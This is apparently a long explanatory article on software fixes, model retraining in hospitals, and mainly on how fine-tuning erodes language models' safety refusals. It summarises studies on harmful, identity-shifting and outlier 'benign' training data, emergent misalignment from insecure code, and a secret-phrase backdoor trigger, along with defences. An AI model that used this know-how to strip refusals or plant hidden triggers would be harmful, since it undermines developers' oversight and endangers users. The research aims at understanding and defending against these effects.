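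Adams grouped the defects by how long, on average, a user would run the software before encountering each one. The averages for the nine products are below.

| Average years of use before a user meets the defect | Share of fixes (%) | Share of failures users experience (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,580 | 28.2 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 18.7 | 4.4 |
| 158 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| 15.8 | 2.5 | 18.7 |
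| 5 | 1.0 | 23.7 |
| 1.58 | 0.4 | 30.0 |

An average of 5,000 years means that if 5,000 customers each ran the program for a year, about one of them would encounter the defect. The two groups with the rarest defects accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. The two groups with the most frequent defects accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. The pattern was almost the same in all nine products, so it probably wasn't due to one team's habits.

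Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes comes from fixing the few defects that cause frequent failures, which are found early in a program's life. Once a program had been in use for long enough, a typical customer did better to install a fix only after encountering the problem. Installing every available fix risked introducing new design errors to prevent failures that the customer would almost certainly never have had.

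Cobb and Mills go further and say Adams found that most failures originated in an attempt to fix another failure. This would be strong evidence that maintenance causes failures, but it comes from their one-sentence summary of his work, in an article promoting a method of programming with fewer later fixes. Adams's recommendation does not depend on this claim. If the fixes prevent almost no failures, a small risk from each one is enough to outweigh their benefit.

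### When a fix is worth making

The bargain can be written as a simple rule. Suppose a defect causes failures at a rate a, and everything else in the program causes them at a rate c. Before the fix, the total rate is c + a. The fix removes the defect, but with probability p it adds a new fault that causes failures at a rate b. The expected rate after the fix is c + pb. The fix therefore lowers the expected rate only if

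a > pb.

In an example with invented numbers, a defect crashes a company's server twice a year. The available patch has a 10% chance of adding a fault that would cause 15 crashes a year, so it adds an average of 1.5 crashes a year (pb). The company should install it, because on average it prevents a net half a crash a year. A second company uses the software less heavily, and the same defect crashes its server only once a year. If the new fault would still cause 15 crashes a year, the patch adds a net half a crash a year on average. But there is a 90% chance that the second company would install the patch without getting the new fault and be pleased with it, which is one reason people are slow to notice a bad maintenance policy.

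Adams's table gives an estimate of b if new faults cause failures about as often as existing ones. Weighting each row's failure rate by its share of fixes gives an average of 0.0084 failures per year of use, or one in about 118 years. The table below applies the rule with three of the estimates of p given above.

| Chance that a fix adds a fault | pb, as one failure in | Fixes that do more harm than good |
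|---|---|---|
| 7% (Jones) | 1,690 years | 33% |
| 14.8% (Yin and colleagues, low) | 800 years | 62% |
| 24.4% (Yin and colleagues, high) | 485 years | 80% |

For a typical user who has not yet met the defects, between a third and four-fifths of these fixes would not be worth installing. This estimate is rough because it combines data on IBM products from one era with data on operating systems from another, and it treats every incorrect fix as adding a fault, although some only fail to remove the old one. If a fix works with probability q, it is worth installing only when qa exceeds pb.

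The rule also treats all failures as equally bad. If they are not, a and b have to be multiplied by the severity of each failure. A patch that stops a weekly formatting error but occasionally deletes a customer's records could reduce the number of failures and still make the software worse.

The calculation fails more seriously for security flaws, because attackers look for rare defects on purpose. A flaw that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years may be met every day once an attacker knows how to trigger it. The value of a then depends on who is looking for the flaw, and Adams's advice to wait for a problem becomes dangerous. Jailbreaks are flaws of this kind, which is the strongest reason for a developer to keep patching a model's safety behaviour even if each patch carries a substantial risk.

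### Negative flips

The chance that a fix introduces a fault is harder to keep low when retraining a model than when patching a program. When a programmer changes three lines, a reviewer can read them, work out which functions depend on them and test those first. Training typically adjusts a very large number of weights by small amounts, and there is no list of the behaviours that depend on each one. An edit to the system prompt is closer to a small code change, at least in that people can read it. After retraining, the practical way to find out what changed is to run both versions on the same cases.

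Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts and it fails 50. An update fixes 20 of those failures but makes the model fail 15 prompts it used to pass, so it now fails 50 − 20 + 15 = 45. The pass rate has risen from 95% to 95.5%, and a release note could truthfully call this an improvement. But the 15 new failures, called negative flips, make up 1.5% of all prompts and a third of the updated model's failures.

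A developer who publishes only the pass rates before and after an update gives readers very little information about how many negative flips it caused, meaning prompts that passed before the update and fail after it. If an update reduces failures from 50 to 45, it may have repaired five prompts and broken none, or repaired all 50 and broken 45 others. Any number of negative flips between 0 and 45 is also possible.

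The same break-even rule applies to model updates. With 20 repairs and 15 negative flips, the update is worthwhile if the average new failure does less than 20/15, or 1.33, times as much harm as the average repaired one. New failures may well do more harm, because people who use a model every day learn where it makes mistakes and check its work there. They have no reason to check the tasks it has always done correctly, which are the tasks where negative flips occur.

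Negative flips are harder to measure in language models than in ordinary programs. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same version can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. If each of the 1,000 prompts had an independent 95% chance of passing on every run, two runs of the same unchanged model would show about 47 apparent negative flips (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05). If the same 50 prompts always failed and the rest always passed, there would be none. The 15 flips in the example could therefore be real damage or noise. To find out, the developer has to run the old version twice and count the flips between runs.

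*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades and how to correct it, describes a test of GPT-4 on an examination for trainee radiologists. When the researchers repeated the questions several months later, the model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The rate of negative flips, meaning right answers that became wrong, can be no higher than this and is probably well below it. The figure also includes wrong answers that became right, wrong answers that became different wrong answers, and any variation that would have occurred if the questions had been repeated the same day. Even so, a quarter is a large share for a doctor who has come to rely on particular answers. The review relays a suggestion that OpenAI may have caused the drift by optimizing the model for other goals.

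### Keeping what already worked

Machine-learning researchers have long called an extreme form of the problem catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new material loses what it learned before. Guan and colleagues list three kinds of remedy.

The simplest method is rehearsal, in which the developer mixes old examples into the new training data so that any step which damages performance on them also raises the training loss. Rehearsal protects only the kinds of cases that someone thought to include. It may also be impractical for a company fine-tuning someone else's model, since it does not have the original data.

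Regularization penalizes change itself. In a basic version, training minimizes

L_new(w) + λ‖w − w_old‖²,

where L_new is the loss on the new task, w is the new set of weights, w_old is the old set, and λ controls how strongly the old weights hold the new ones in place. With λ at zero, training ignores the old model. As λ grows, the new model approaches the old one, and both the negative flips and the repairs disappear. The penalty can also apply to the model's answers, by charging the new version for departing from the old one on cases that the old one got right. This is usually closer to what the developer wants, because two models with quite different weights can give the same answers. Entesari and Fazlyab's method also works at the level of answers when it limits the share of safety prompts that may get worse.

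The third remedy is to freeze some of the model's components and train only the rest. The frozen weights stay the same, but the model's behavior can still change because everything the frozen parts compute passes through parts that have changed.

All of these have a drawback. Some of the old model's correct answers were lucky guesses, and a new model that reasons better may get a few of them wrong. A developer who allows no negative flips would have to reject the new model. Similarly, a software team can avoid introducing faults by never changing its code, but then the existing faults remain.

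### Retraining models in hospitals

Hospitals have used models to predict risks such as death or kidney failure for long enough to see how the models perform when nobody retrains them. Guan and colleagues describe a study of four models that predicted deaths in hospital from 1.83 million Maryland discharge records. The models stayed effective for more than a year after training and then gradually declined. Models of risk in cardiac surgery, tested on British data from 2012 to 2019, also got worse. Patients, treatments and record-keeping had changed while the models stayed the same.

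Retraining is the obvious response, and Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, work out when it repays its cost. They add up the cost of errors and the cost of retraining over T periods:

total cost = eN(αk + Σ error rate in each period).

Here N is the number of predictions in a period, e is the cost of one error and k is the number of times the owner retrains. The cost of one retraining is α, measured against the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. They then prove a limit on how often the best schedule can retrain:

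k ≤ T − √(α/L),

where L is the most that training on one further period's data can change the model's error rate. Take a horizon of 12 months and suppose that a further month of data changes the error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, so L is 0.002. If a retraining costs as much as getting 10% of a month's predictions wrong, the limit is 4.9, so the owner should retrain at most four times. If it costs three times as much, the limit falls below zero and the owner should not retrain at all. (These inputs are invented.)

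Regol and colleagues tested a method that forecasts a model's future performance and retrains only when the forecast justifies it. It beat the existing methods on seven classification datasets, two of them synthetic. Systems that retrain whenever they detect a shift in the data did badly when retraining was expensive because they retrained far too often, much as a fixed maintenance schedule can lead to unnecessary engine overhauls.

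Their formula improves on the break-even rule by including the passage of time, but it uses only the average error rate. An update that repairs 20 cases and breaks 15 counts as a gain of five. They note that deploying a new model generally carries a higher risk, and an owner could add this to α as part of the cost of retraining. But a fixed cost will be too low if the new fault goes unnoticed, because the fault does damage in every period until somebody finds it.

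Such a fault can be easiest to miss when it affects rare conditions. Guan and colleagues warn that updating a medical model can make it forget rare diseases or particular groups of patients. If a disease affects one patient in 500, a retrained model that misses every case loses at most 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy, and a one-point improvement on common conditions would more than offset that loss.

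False alarms can also fail to show up in the headline measure because it depends only on the order of patients' scores. Developers usually judge these models by discrimination, the ability to rank patients correctly. The standard measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. But a hospital sounds an alarm when a score passes a fixed threshold, so it also needs calibration, meaning that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition.

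In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a condition, and an alarm sounds at a predicted risk of 20%. With the old model, it sounds for 80 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are well. Retraining then raises every patient's score without changing their ranking, and the alarm now sounds for 90 of those who are ill and 180 of those who are well. False alarms have doubled, but the discrimination score is unchanged. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which discrimination held steady while calibration got worse. The cause was change in the patients, not retraining, so the study shows that a discrimination score can fail to reveal worsening calibration, but not that retraining causes it.

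Repeated retraining could make a hospital's model worse through the hospital's own records, because an alarm influences what doctors write down. If doctors record the condition in a third of the 90 patients who triggered a false alarm, and eventually find the 20 cases the model missed, the next training set contains 130 apparent cases instead of 100. A model trained on those records overestimates how common the condition is, so it gives higher scores and raises more false alarms, some of which also enter the records as cases. In the same records, only 60 of the old model's 90 false alarms appear false, so measured accuracy can hold steady or even improve while real performance falls.

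Successful treatment has the opposite effect. If doctors respond to a correct alarm early enough to prevent the condition, the records show a patient who never had it, and the next model is trained to classify such patients as safe. Which effect is larger will vary between hospitals and conditions. To find out, a hospital has to count false alarms and missed cases at the threshold it uses, and check them against diagnoses by doctors who did not see the alarm.

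## Controlled experiments: what fine-tuning does to safety behaviour

Researchers can isolate the effect of retraining more easily in language models than in hospital records, where the patients were changing at the same time. They can copy a model, fine-tune the copy and give both versions the same harmful requests. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the fine-tuning.

### The first experiments

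Most later work builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune with their own data, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's openly released model with seven billion weights. Both companies had trained these models to refuse harmful requests. The researchers tested the models with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

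The experiments used three kinds of training data. The first paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The second had no harmful content but trained the model to take on a new identity that put obedience first. The third was ordinary data from Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with answers, and from LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images.

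| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful answers before and after (%) | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmful answers before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0 → 18.8 |

The starting rates differ because each kind of data came with its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training.

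Ordinary data did far less damage than harmful or identity-shifting data. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8%, while fine-tuning on Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples raised it to 31.8%. The experiments with harmful and identity-shifting data are about sabotage, and they matter mainly to companies that let strangers fine-tune their models. They have little bearing on maintenance, because nobody maintains a model with data designed to break it.

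The effects of ordinary data are smaller but more relevant, and they include many negative flips. Training Llama-2 on Alpaca raised the number of harmful answers from 1 to 53 out of 330 requests (0.3% to 16.1%), so the new model gave harmful answers to at least 52 requests that the old model had handled safely. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same calculation gives at least 87. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, because Qi and colleagues set both models to choose the most probable words instead of sampling.

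Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were also consistently more likely to succeed after ordinary fine-tuning than requests in other categories. A safety test that left out those four categories would have underestimated the damage.

### A few examples can do most of the damage

Some harmless examples are much more damaging than others. In 2024 He, Xia and Henderson searched ordinary datasets for examples that would push a model's weights in a similar direction to harmful examples. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 of these raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 examples chosen at random.

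That search needed a set of harmful examples for comparison. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, needed no such set. They looked for outliers, meaning examples that would move the weights unusually far if the model trained on them. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Harm is GPT-4's average grade from 1 to 5, and usefulness is a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model follows instructions.

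| Training data | Harm (Alpaca) | Usefulness (Alpaca) | Harm (Dolly) | Usefulness (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 3.61 | 1.21 | 2.91 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 3.92 | 1.61 | 3.36 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.48 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.18 for harm and 5.40 for usefulness. Fine-tuning on a hundred random examples left the harm score about the same. Fine-tuning on a hundred outliers roughly tripled it, bringing it close to the 3.55 that explicitly harmful data produced. All the fine-tuned models became less useful, but the ones trained on outliers were no less useful than the others, so a customer who checked only the quality of the answers would have had no reason to suspect them.

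The outliers give some idea of which ordinary datasets are risky, although nobody would pick out the worst hundred examples by accident. In a first version of the search, over 90% of the selected examples had very short answers. (The outliers in the table come from a second version that corrected for length.) When the researchers then trained the model on random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens, it gave many more harmful answers, though these were also very short, which limits their usefulness. A company that fine-tunes a model to label each support ticket with a single word would be using short-answer data like this.

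Training on short answers can't fully explain why fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama-2 and Mistral models succeeded more often after training on mathematics and code, as well as on sentiment classification, where the right answer is usually one word.

Later training did not reliably undo the damage. Guan, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outliers, then trained it again on 2,000 ordinary examples. Most of the harm remained, although it faded faster when the second round used medical questions and a high learning rate. If this holds more widely, a fault from an early round of fine-tuning can persist through later rounds that were harmless themselves.

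The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Qi and colleagues found that training Llama-2 on the whole of Alpaca raised its average harm score from 1.05 to 1.79. In the outlier study, the score rose from 1.18 to 1.38, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across three runs. Both teams used the same model, dataset and 330 requests, so the gap probably comes from how they trained the model or graded its answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that such differences make studies hard to compare directly.

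### How far better settings help

Kim and colleagues believe that poor training settings cause most of the loss. Other results partly support this. In the 2023 experiments, Llama-2 gave more harmful answers when the learning rate was higher and each adjustment used fewer examples. The outliers also did less damage at lower learning rates. But Llama-2 reached 16.1% on Alpaca with the officially recommended settings, so a customer who used them would still have had the problem.

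Tuned settings also had drawbacks that the headline figures don't show. The table shows three models after training on Dolly with ordinary settings, with the best settings the researchers found, and with their method of averaging the weights during training.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Score on complex harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
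| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Ordinary | 16 | 58 | 80 |
| | Tuned | 5 | 49 | 75 |
| | Averaged | 3 | 37 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Ordinary | 63 | 83 | 89 |
| | Tuned | 13 | 67 | 80 |
| | Averaged | 3 | 71 | 88 |
| Phi-3, 3 billion | Ordinary | 49 | 80 | 83 |
| | Tuned | 18 | 66 | 78 |
| | Averaged | 2 | 49 | 79 |

Tuning worked very well against plain harmful requests but much less well against jailbreaks, about half of which still succeeded against Llama-2. Some of those jailbreaks may also have worked before fine-tuning, in which case no training setting could be expected to stop them. The tuned models also did five to nine points worse on complex harmless requests. Averaging avoided most of this decline in two of the three models.

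It is less clear why averaging works. Kim and colleagues say it preserves what the original model knew about safety. Their formula for the average after step t is

A_t = ηA_(t−1) + (1 − η)w_t,

where w_t is the current set of weights and A_0 is the original model. In their comparison of several values, η = 0.25 gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. At that value the original model's share of the average is 0.25^t, which is about one part in a million after ten steps. Almost nothing of the original weights would survive a normal training run, so the improvement probably has some other cause.

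Penalizing any change in the weights worked poorly. On Dolly, it reduced attack success only from 16.0% to 14.4% and lowered the usefulness score from 4.46 to 3.81. On Alpaca, it made no difference to safety and still made the model less useful. The penalty restricts every weight equally, whether or not the model's refusals depend on it.

The best evidence that the damage is avoidable comes from ORCA, another collection of instructions and answers. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on 15,000 ORCA examples, none of the harmful requests succeeded. With 50,000 examples, 0.19% did. These models were also at least about as useful as those trained on Dolly or Alpaca. So harmless data do not always weaken a model's refusals, even when other harmless data do. ORCA resembled safety training data more than the other datasets did, but the researchers found the resemblance too slight to account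 for the difference.

A company can't assume that its own data will behave like ORCA, and finding good settings takes trial and error. It also has to run safety tests on each attempt to tell which settings were good.

### Training in one language and testing in another

Most of this work was done in English. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 harmless English prompts and answers translated into eight other languages, from Spanish to Tagalog. They used each version to fine-tune six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights. With repeats and variations, the study covered 357 models. Each one received 440 harmful requests in English and, if it had been fine-tuned in another language, the same requests in that language.

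In the most striking case, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on the Portuguese data as it had before. Training in English hardly changed its behaviour in English, and after training in other languages it generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English than before. A company that adapted the model for Brazilian customers and then ran the usual English safety test could well have concluded that the update had made it safer.

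A fourfold rise was exceptional, and results varied widely between models. Larger models generally changed less than smaller ones. Qwen3-0.6B had little safety behaviour to lose, since it complied with 83% of harmful requests in English before fine-tuning. After training in Hindi, its compliance with those requests fell to 37%. This is hard to count as a safety gain, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests, and the researchers suspect that training had damaged it.

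Changes in scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably predict changes in harmful compliance, which rose in some models as scores rose and in others as scores fell. The languages were not perfectly comparable because translation quality varied. Native speakers judged 17% of the Irish translations they checked to be inaccurate, compared with 2% or less for the other languages.

This study also offers an independent check on the argument about settings. The researchers deliberately used strong training settings, and repeated part of the work with the update at a quarter of its original strength. The table gives the share of harmful requests in English that two of the models complied with.

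| Model | Training language | Before (%) | Strong settings (%) | Gentler settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | 44.1 |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 36.8 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | 35.0 |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 42.1 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 43.0 |

Gentler settings removed between 47% and 87% of the increase in compliance, depending on the model and language. This fits the view that settings account for much of the damage, but compliance still ended above its starting point in every case. Gentler settings gave no protection when the researchers tested the Hindi-trained Gemma-3-1B in Hindi. Compliance rose from 16.6% to 42.0% with strong settings and to 43.3% with gentle ones, a rise that an English test would not reveal.

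### When bad behaviour spreads

A different effect appears when the training data are narrow and flawed. Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. They then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. After the training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, up from none, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

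Models trained on the same 6,000 tasks with secure answers did not change in this way, so the security flaws caused the change, not training on code itself. The change also differs from losing refusals. A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas the models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to people who had not asked for anything harmful. A test made up only of dangerous requests could miss this.

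Real code often contains security flaws, so a company could plausibly train on some by accident. A few flawed files are unlikely to produce the effect, though. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which it appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. Most of the datasets that produce the effect were also at least partly generated by other language models, and nobody has established how often naturally occurring data would produce it. The researchers also caution that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

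Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion weights. Betley and colleagues cite other teams that found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. The two sides probably differ over what counts as consistent. They agree that the effect tends to be worse in larger models, so experiments on small models may understate the risk for a company like OpenAI.

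The studies also disagree about whether stopping training early would prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights after every ten training steps. Misalignment set in after about 40 steps, while the model was still getting better at the programming task, so they doubted there was a good moment to stop. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually master the task before they become misaligned, and that stopping in time preserves more than 90% of task performance. For models whose training only the developer can stop partway, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

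Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried a range of learning schedules and found none that clearly gave a better-behaved model for the same fit to the training data. This is compatible with the success of early stopping, which seems to improve behaviour because the model learns the flawed data less thoroughly. For most companies this is a good trade-off, because proper behaviour matters more than the last few per cent of performance on the task. But more training can undo the benefit. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a constraint on the model's internal activity that prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with further passes.

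### Adding safety examples to the training data

For safety, rehearsal means adding some refusals to the new training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples reduced harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 500 reduced them to 19.7%. With 1,000 the rate was 22.1%, so the extra examples seem not to have helped. The rate before fine-tuning was 5.5%, so even the best result reversed less than half of the increase. The researchers were not surprised, because they had only examples to work with, while OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to make the model safe.

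Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which safety examples work best when mixed into fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a varying number of safety examples, then attacked it with jailbreaks. Clear refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over many kinds of harm, worked better than a random selection. With 150 safety examples, the attack success rate was 20% for the chosen set and 27% for the random one. Adding another 100 random examples to the random set lowered its rate to 14%, so quantity mattered more than selection. At 1,000 examples the rates were almost level, at about 6% for the chosen set and 7% for the random one.

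The abstract describes a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more training data, but that result used 100 safety examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. Either percentage is a small addition to the training data.

Pham and colleagues found that models trained on too much safety data began to reject harmless questions. They tested this with questions like how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Kim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between safety and helpfulness with a stricter method, which adjusts each training step so that it doesn't conflict with stored safety examples. The method cut the success rate of plain harmful requests against Llama-2 from 16% to under 1%, but the model's score on complex harmless requests fell from 80 to 68, a much larger loss than tuned settings caused.

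Safety examples can also help against deliberately damaging data. As few as five reduced the harm from the outliers. This is more hopeful than the outlier study's own summary, which reports that most existing defences fail. The kind of example mattered here too. Adding more explicit refusals kept lowering the harm score, while adding more examples from a dataset of mostly neutral answers sometimes raised it slightly.

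### Repairing the model afterwards

After fine-tuning a model, a company can try to restore the safety behaviour the model lost. It can edit the weights, for instance by moving them partway back towards the original. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, point out that this can damage the new skill and may require a copy of the original model. An external filter avoids both problems, but it can miss faults specific to one fine-tuned model.

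One system adds a small network, 3–4% of the size of the main model, that reads the main model's internal activity as a request comes in and estimates whether the request is harmful. The system refuses requests that seem harmful and lets the fine-tuned model answer the rest as usual. A second network generates the right small network for each newly fine-tuned model, so the owner doesn't have to train one.

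They tested this on versions of Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B whose training data the system had not seen. These models had given harmful answers to between 19% and 31% of harmful requests. With the small network attached, every model's rate fell below 1%, while accuracy on its own task stayed within 1% of its previous level on average. This is the best result of any remedy here, with the smallest loss of usefulness.

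However, the repair adds a safeguard but leaves the main model as unsafe as it was. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguard, and the owner has to test it regularly.

### What carries over to a developer's own updates

These experiments are better evidence about cause than any of the field records. An airline could not overhaul a random half of its engines and leave the rest alone for comparison. A fine-tuning researcher chooses what the model trains on, changes nothing else, and can train several copies to see how much the result varies by chance.

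The experiments' weakness is their narrow range of models. Most of the models have fewer than ten billion weights and are free to download, because researchers can afford to fine-tune these hundreds of times. The commercial models tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, are several generations old.

The training procedure is an even bigger difference. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually trains on its own data and stops there. Most of these experiments did the same, so their results apply quite directly to such companies. A developer retraining its own model would normally include safety data, repeat the reinforcement learning that taught the model to refuse, and test the result before release. The experiments with added safety examples imitate only the first of these steps. I don't think we can learn much from the 16% or 32% figures from 2023 about how often a new version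 of ChatGPT is less safe than the old one.

These experiments show what the developer's extra steps have to prevent. Testing before release can catch a large loss of refusals, but only under the conditions tested. The Portuguese-trained Gemma would probably have passed an English test. Betley and colleagues found that some models trained on insecure code seemed well behaved when answering in ordinary prose but gave misaligned answers when asked to write in the format of a computer program.

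As a deliberately extreme example, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase followed them. Without the phrase, the retrained model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the standard test requests, slightly above the original model's 1.8%. With the phrase added, the rate rose to 63.3%.

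## Inside the network: why training on one thing disturbs another

Fine-tuning a model on a company's support tickets can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even if the company didn't intend this. The training program minimizes only the sum of −log p(y | x) over the tickets, where x is a ticket and y is its answer, and refusals don't appear in that sum. Most weights help compute most answers, so if changing a weight makes the ticket answers slightly more probable and a refusal much less probable, the program will make the change.

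### One training step

A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights. Let g_task be the gradient of the loss on the new data, and g_safe the gradient of the safety loss, which is −log p of a refusal given a harmful request. After one small step on the new data,

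change in safety loss ≈ −η (g_task · g_safe).

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, η is 0.1 and g_safe is (2, 1). If g_task is (1, 1), the product is 3 and the safety loss falls by 0.3, which makes the refusal about 35% more probable. If g_task is (−2, 1), which could come from an equally harmless task, the product is −3. The step then raises the first weight by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.1, so the safety loss rises by 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the refusal becomes about a quarter less probable.

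*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative products in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. The method in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient. In the example, it would change (−2, 1) to (−0.8, 1.6), whose product with (2, 1) is zero. The developer needs safety examples to calculate g_safe, so the method, like rehearsal, protects only the behaviour those examples cover.

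A product of zero at the start does not guarantee safety later, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss on a task is −x − xy, where x and y are the two weights, and refusals depend only on y and work best when y is 0. Starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the first step raises x to 0.1 and leaves y at 0. From there, raising y also lowers the task loss, so y reaches 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 after the next three steps.

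This bending is central to the theory of Springer and colleagues. They first calculate the effect of updates in random directions. In a model with seven billion weights and, say, a thousand directions that matter for safety, a random update would have about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so fine-tuning would be almost harmless. They then prove that, under certain conditions, bending makes the damage grow at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early on. Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum damage by sixteen.

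The experiments did not test that law, because calculating the bending in a real model took too much computation. Springer and colleagues instead measured the simpler overlap between a finished update and the sensitive directions, in two models with up to three billion weights. When they trained all the weights, the overlap mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones. It did not clearly separate them with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

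### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the simplest explanation for lost refusals. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a small model that learns to classify coloured clusters of points, two colours at a time. After ordinary training on later pairs, the model no longer recognizes the earlier ones, because each round of training rewards it only for the current pair. On this account, a model loses its refusals along with everything else that the new data do not exercise.

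In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca and tested both its refusals and its general knowledge.

| Alpaca examples | Weights trained | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | General knowledge score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| 100 | All | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| 5,000 | All | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| 100 | LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 |
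| 5,000 | LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Training all the weights on 5,000 examples made the model forget so much that its knowledge score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. But training on the same examples with LoRA lowered the score by only three points while harmful requests succeeded seven times as often as before, so general forgetting cannot explain this loss of safety.

A few safety examples also restored the refusals. In a model trained on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples reduced the success rate of harmful requests to zero. After 5,000 ordinary examples, fifty were enough. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, so most of that knowledge probably survived the ordinary training.

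Guo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. When they read the model's internal activity layer by layer, the signal for refusal still rose, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and further. They also copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. But a model does very little after its final layer, so the copy replaced almost the whole calculation and would have restored refusal wherever the fault lay.

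### Harmless examples that act like harmful ones

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used the same dot product to search for risky training examples, comparing each example's gradient with the average gradient of ten harmful ones. Here a positive product means that training on the ordinary example should make harmful answers more likely.

Ranking examples by this product alone did not work. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to the harmful ones, 47% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 53% for the 100 least similar. They then lowered each example's score for similarity to safe answers. The new top 100 gave 67% and the new bottom 100 gave 4%. The examples that damaged Llama-2 also did more damage than random ones to a Llama-3 model and a Gemma model, so the risk depends partly on the data.

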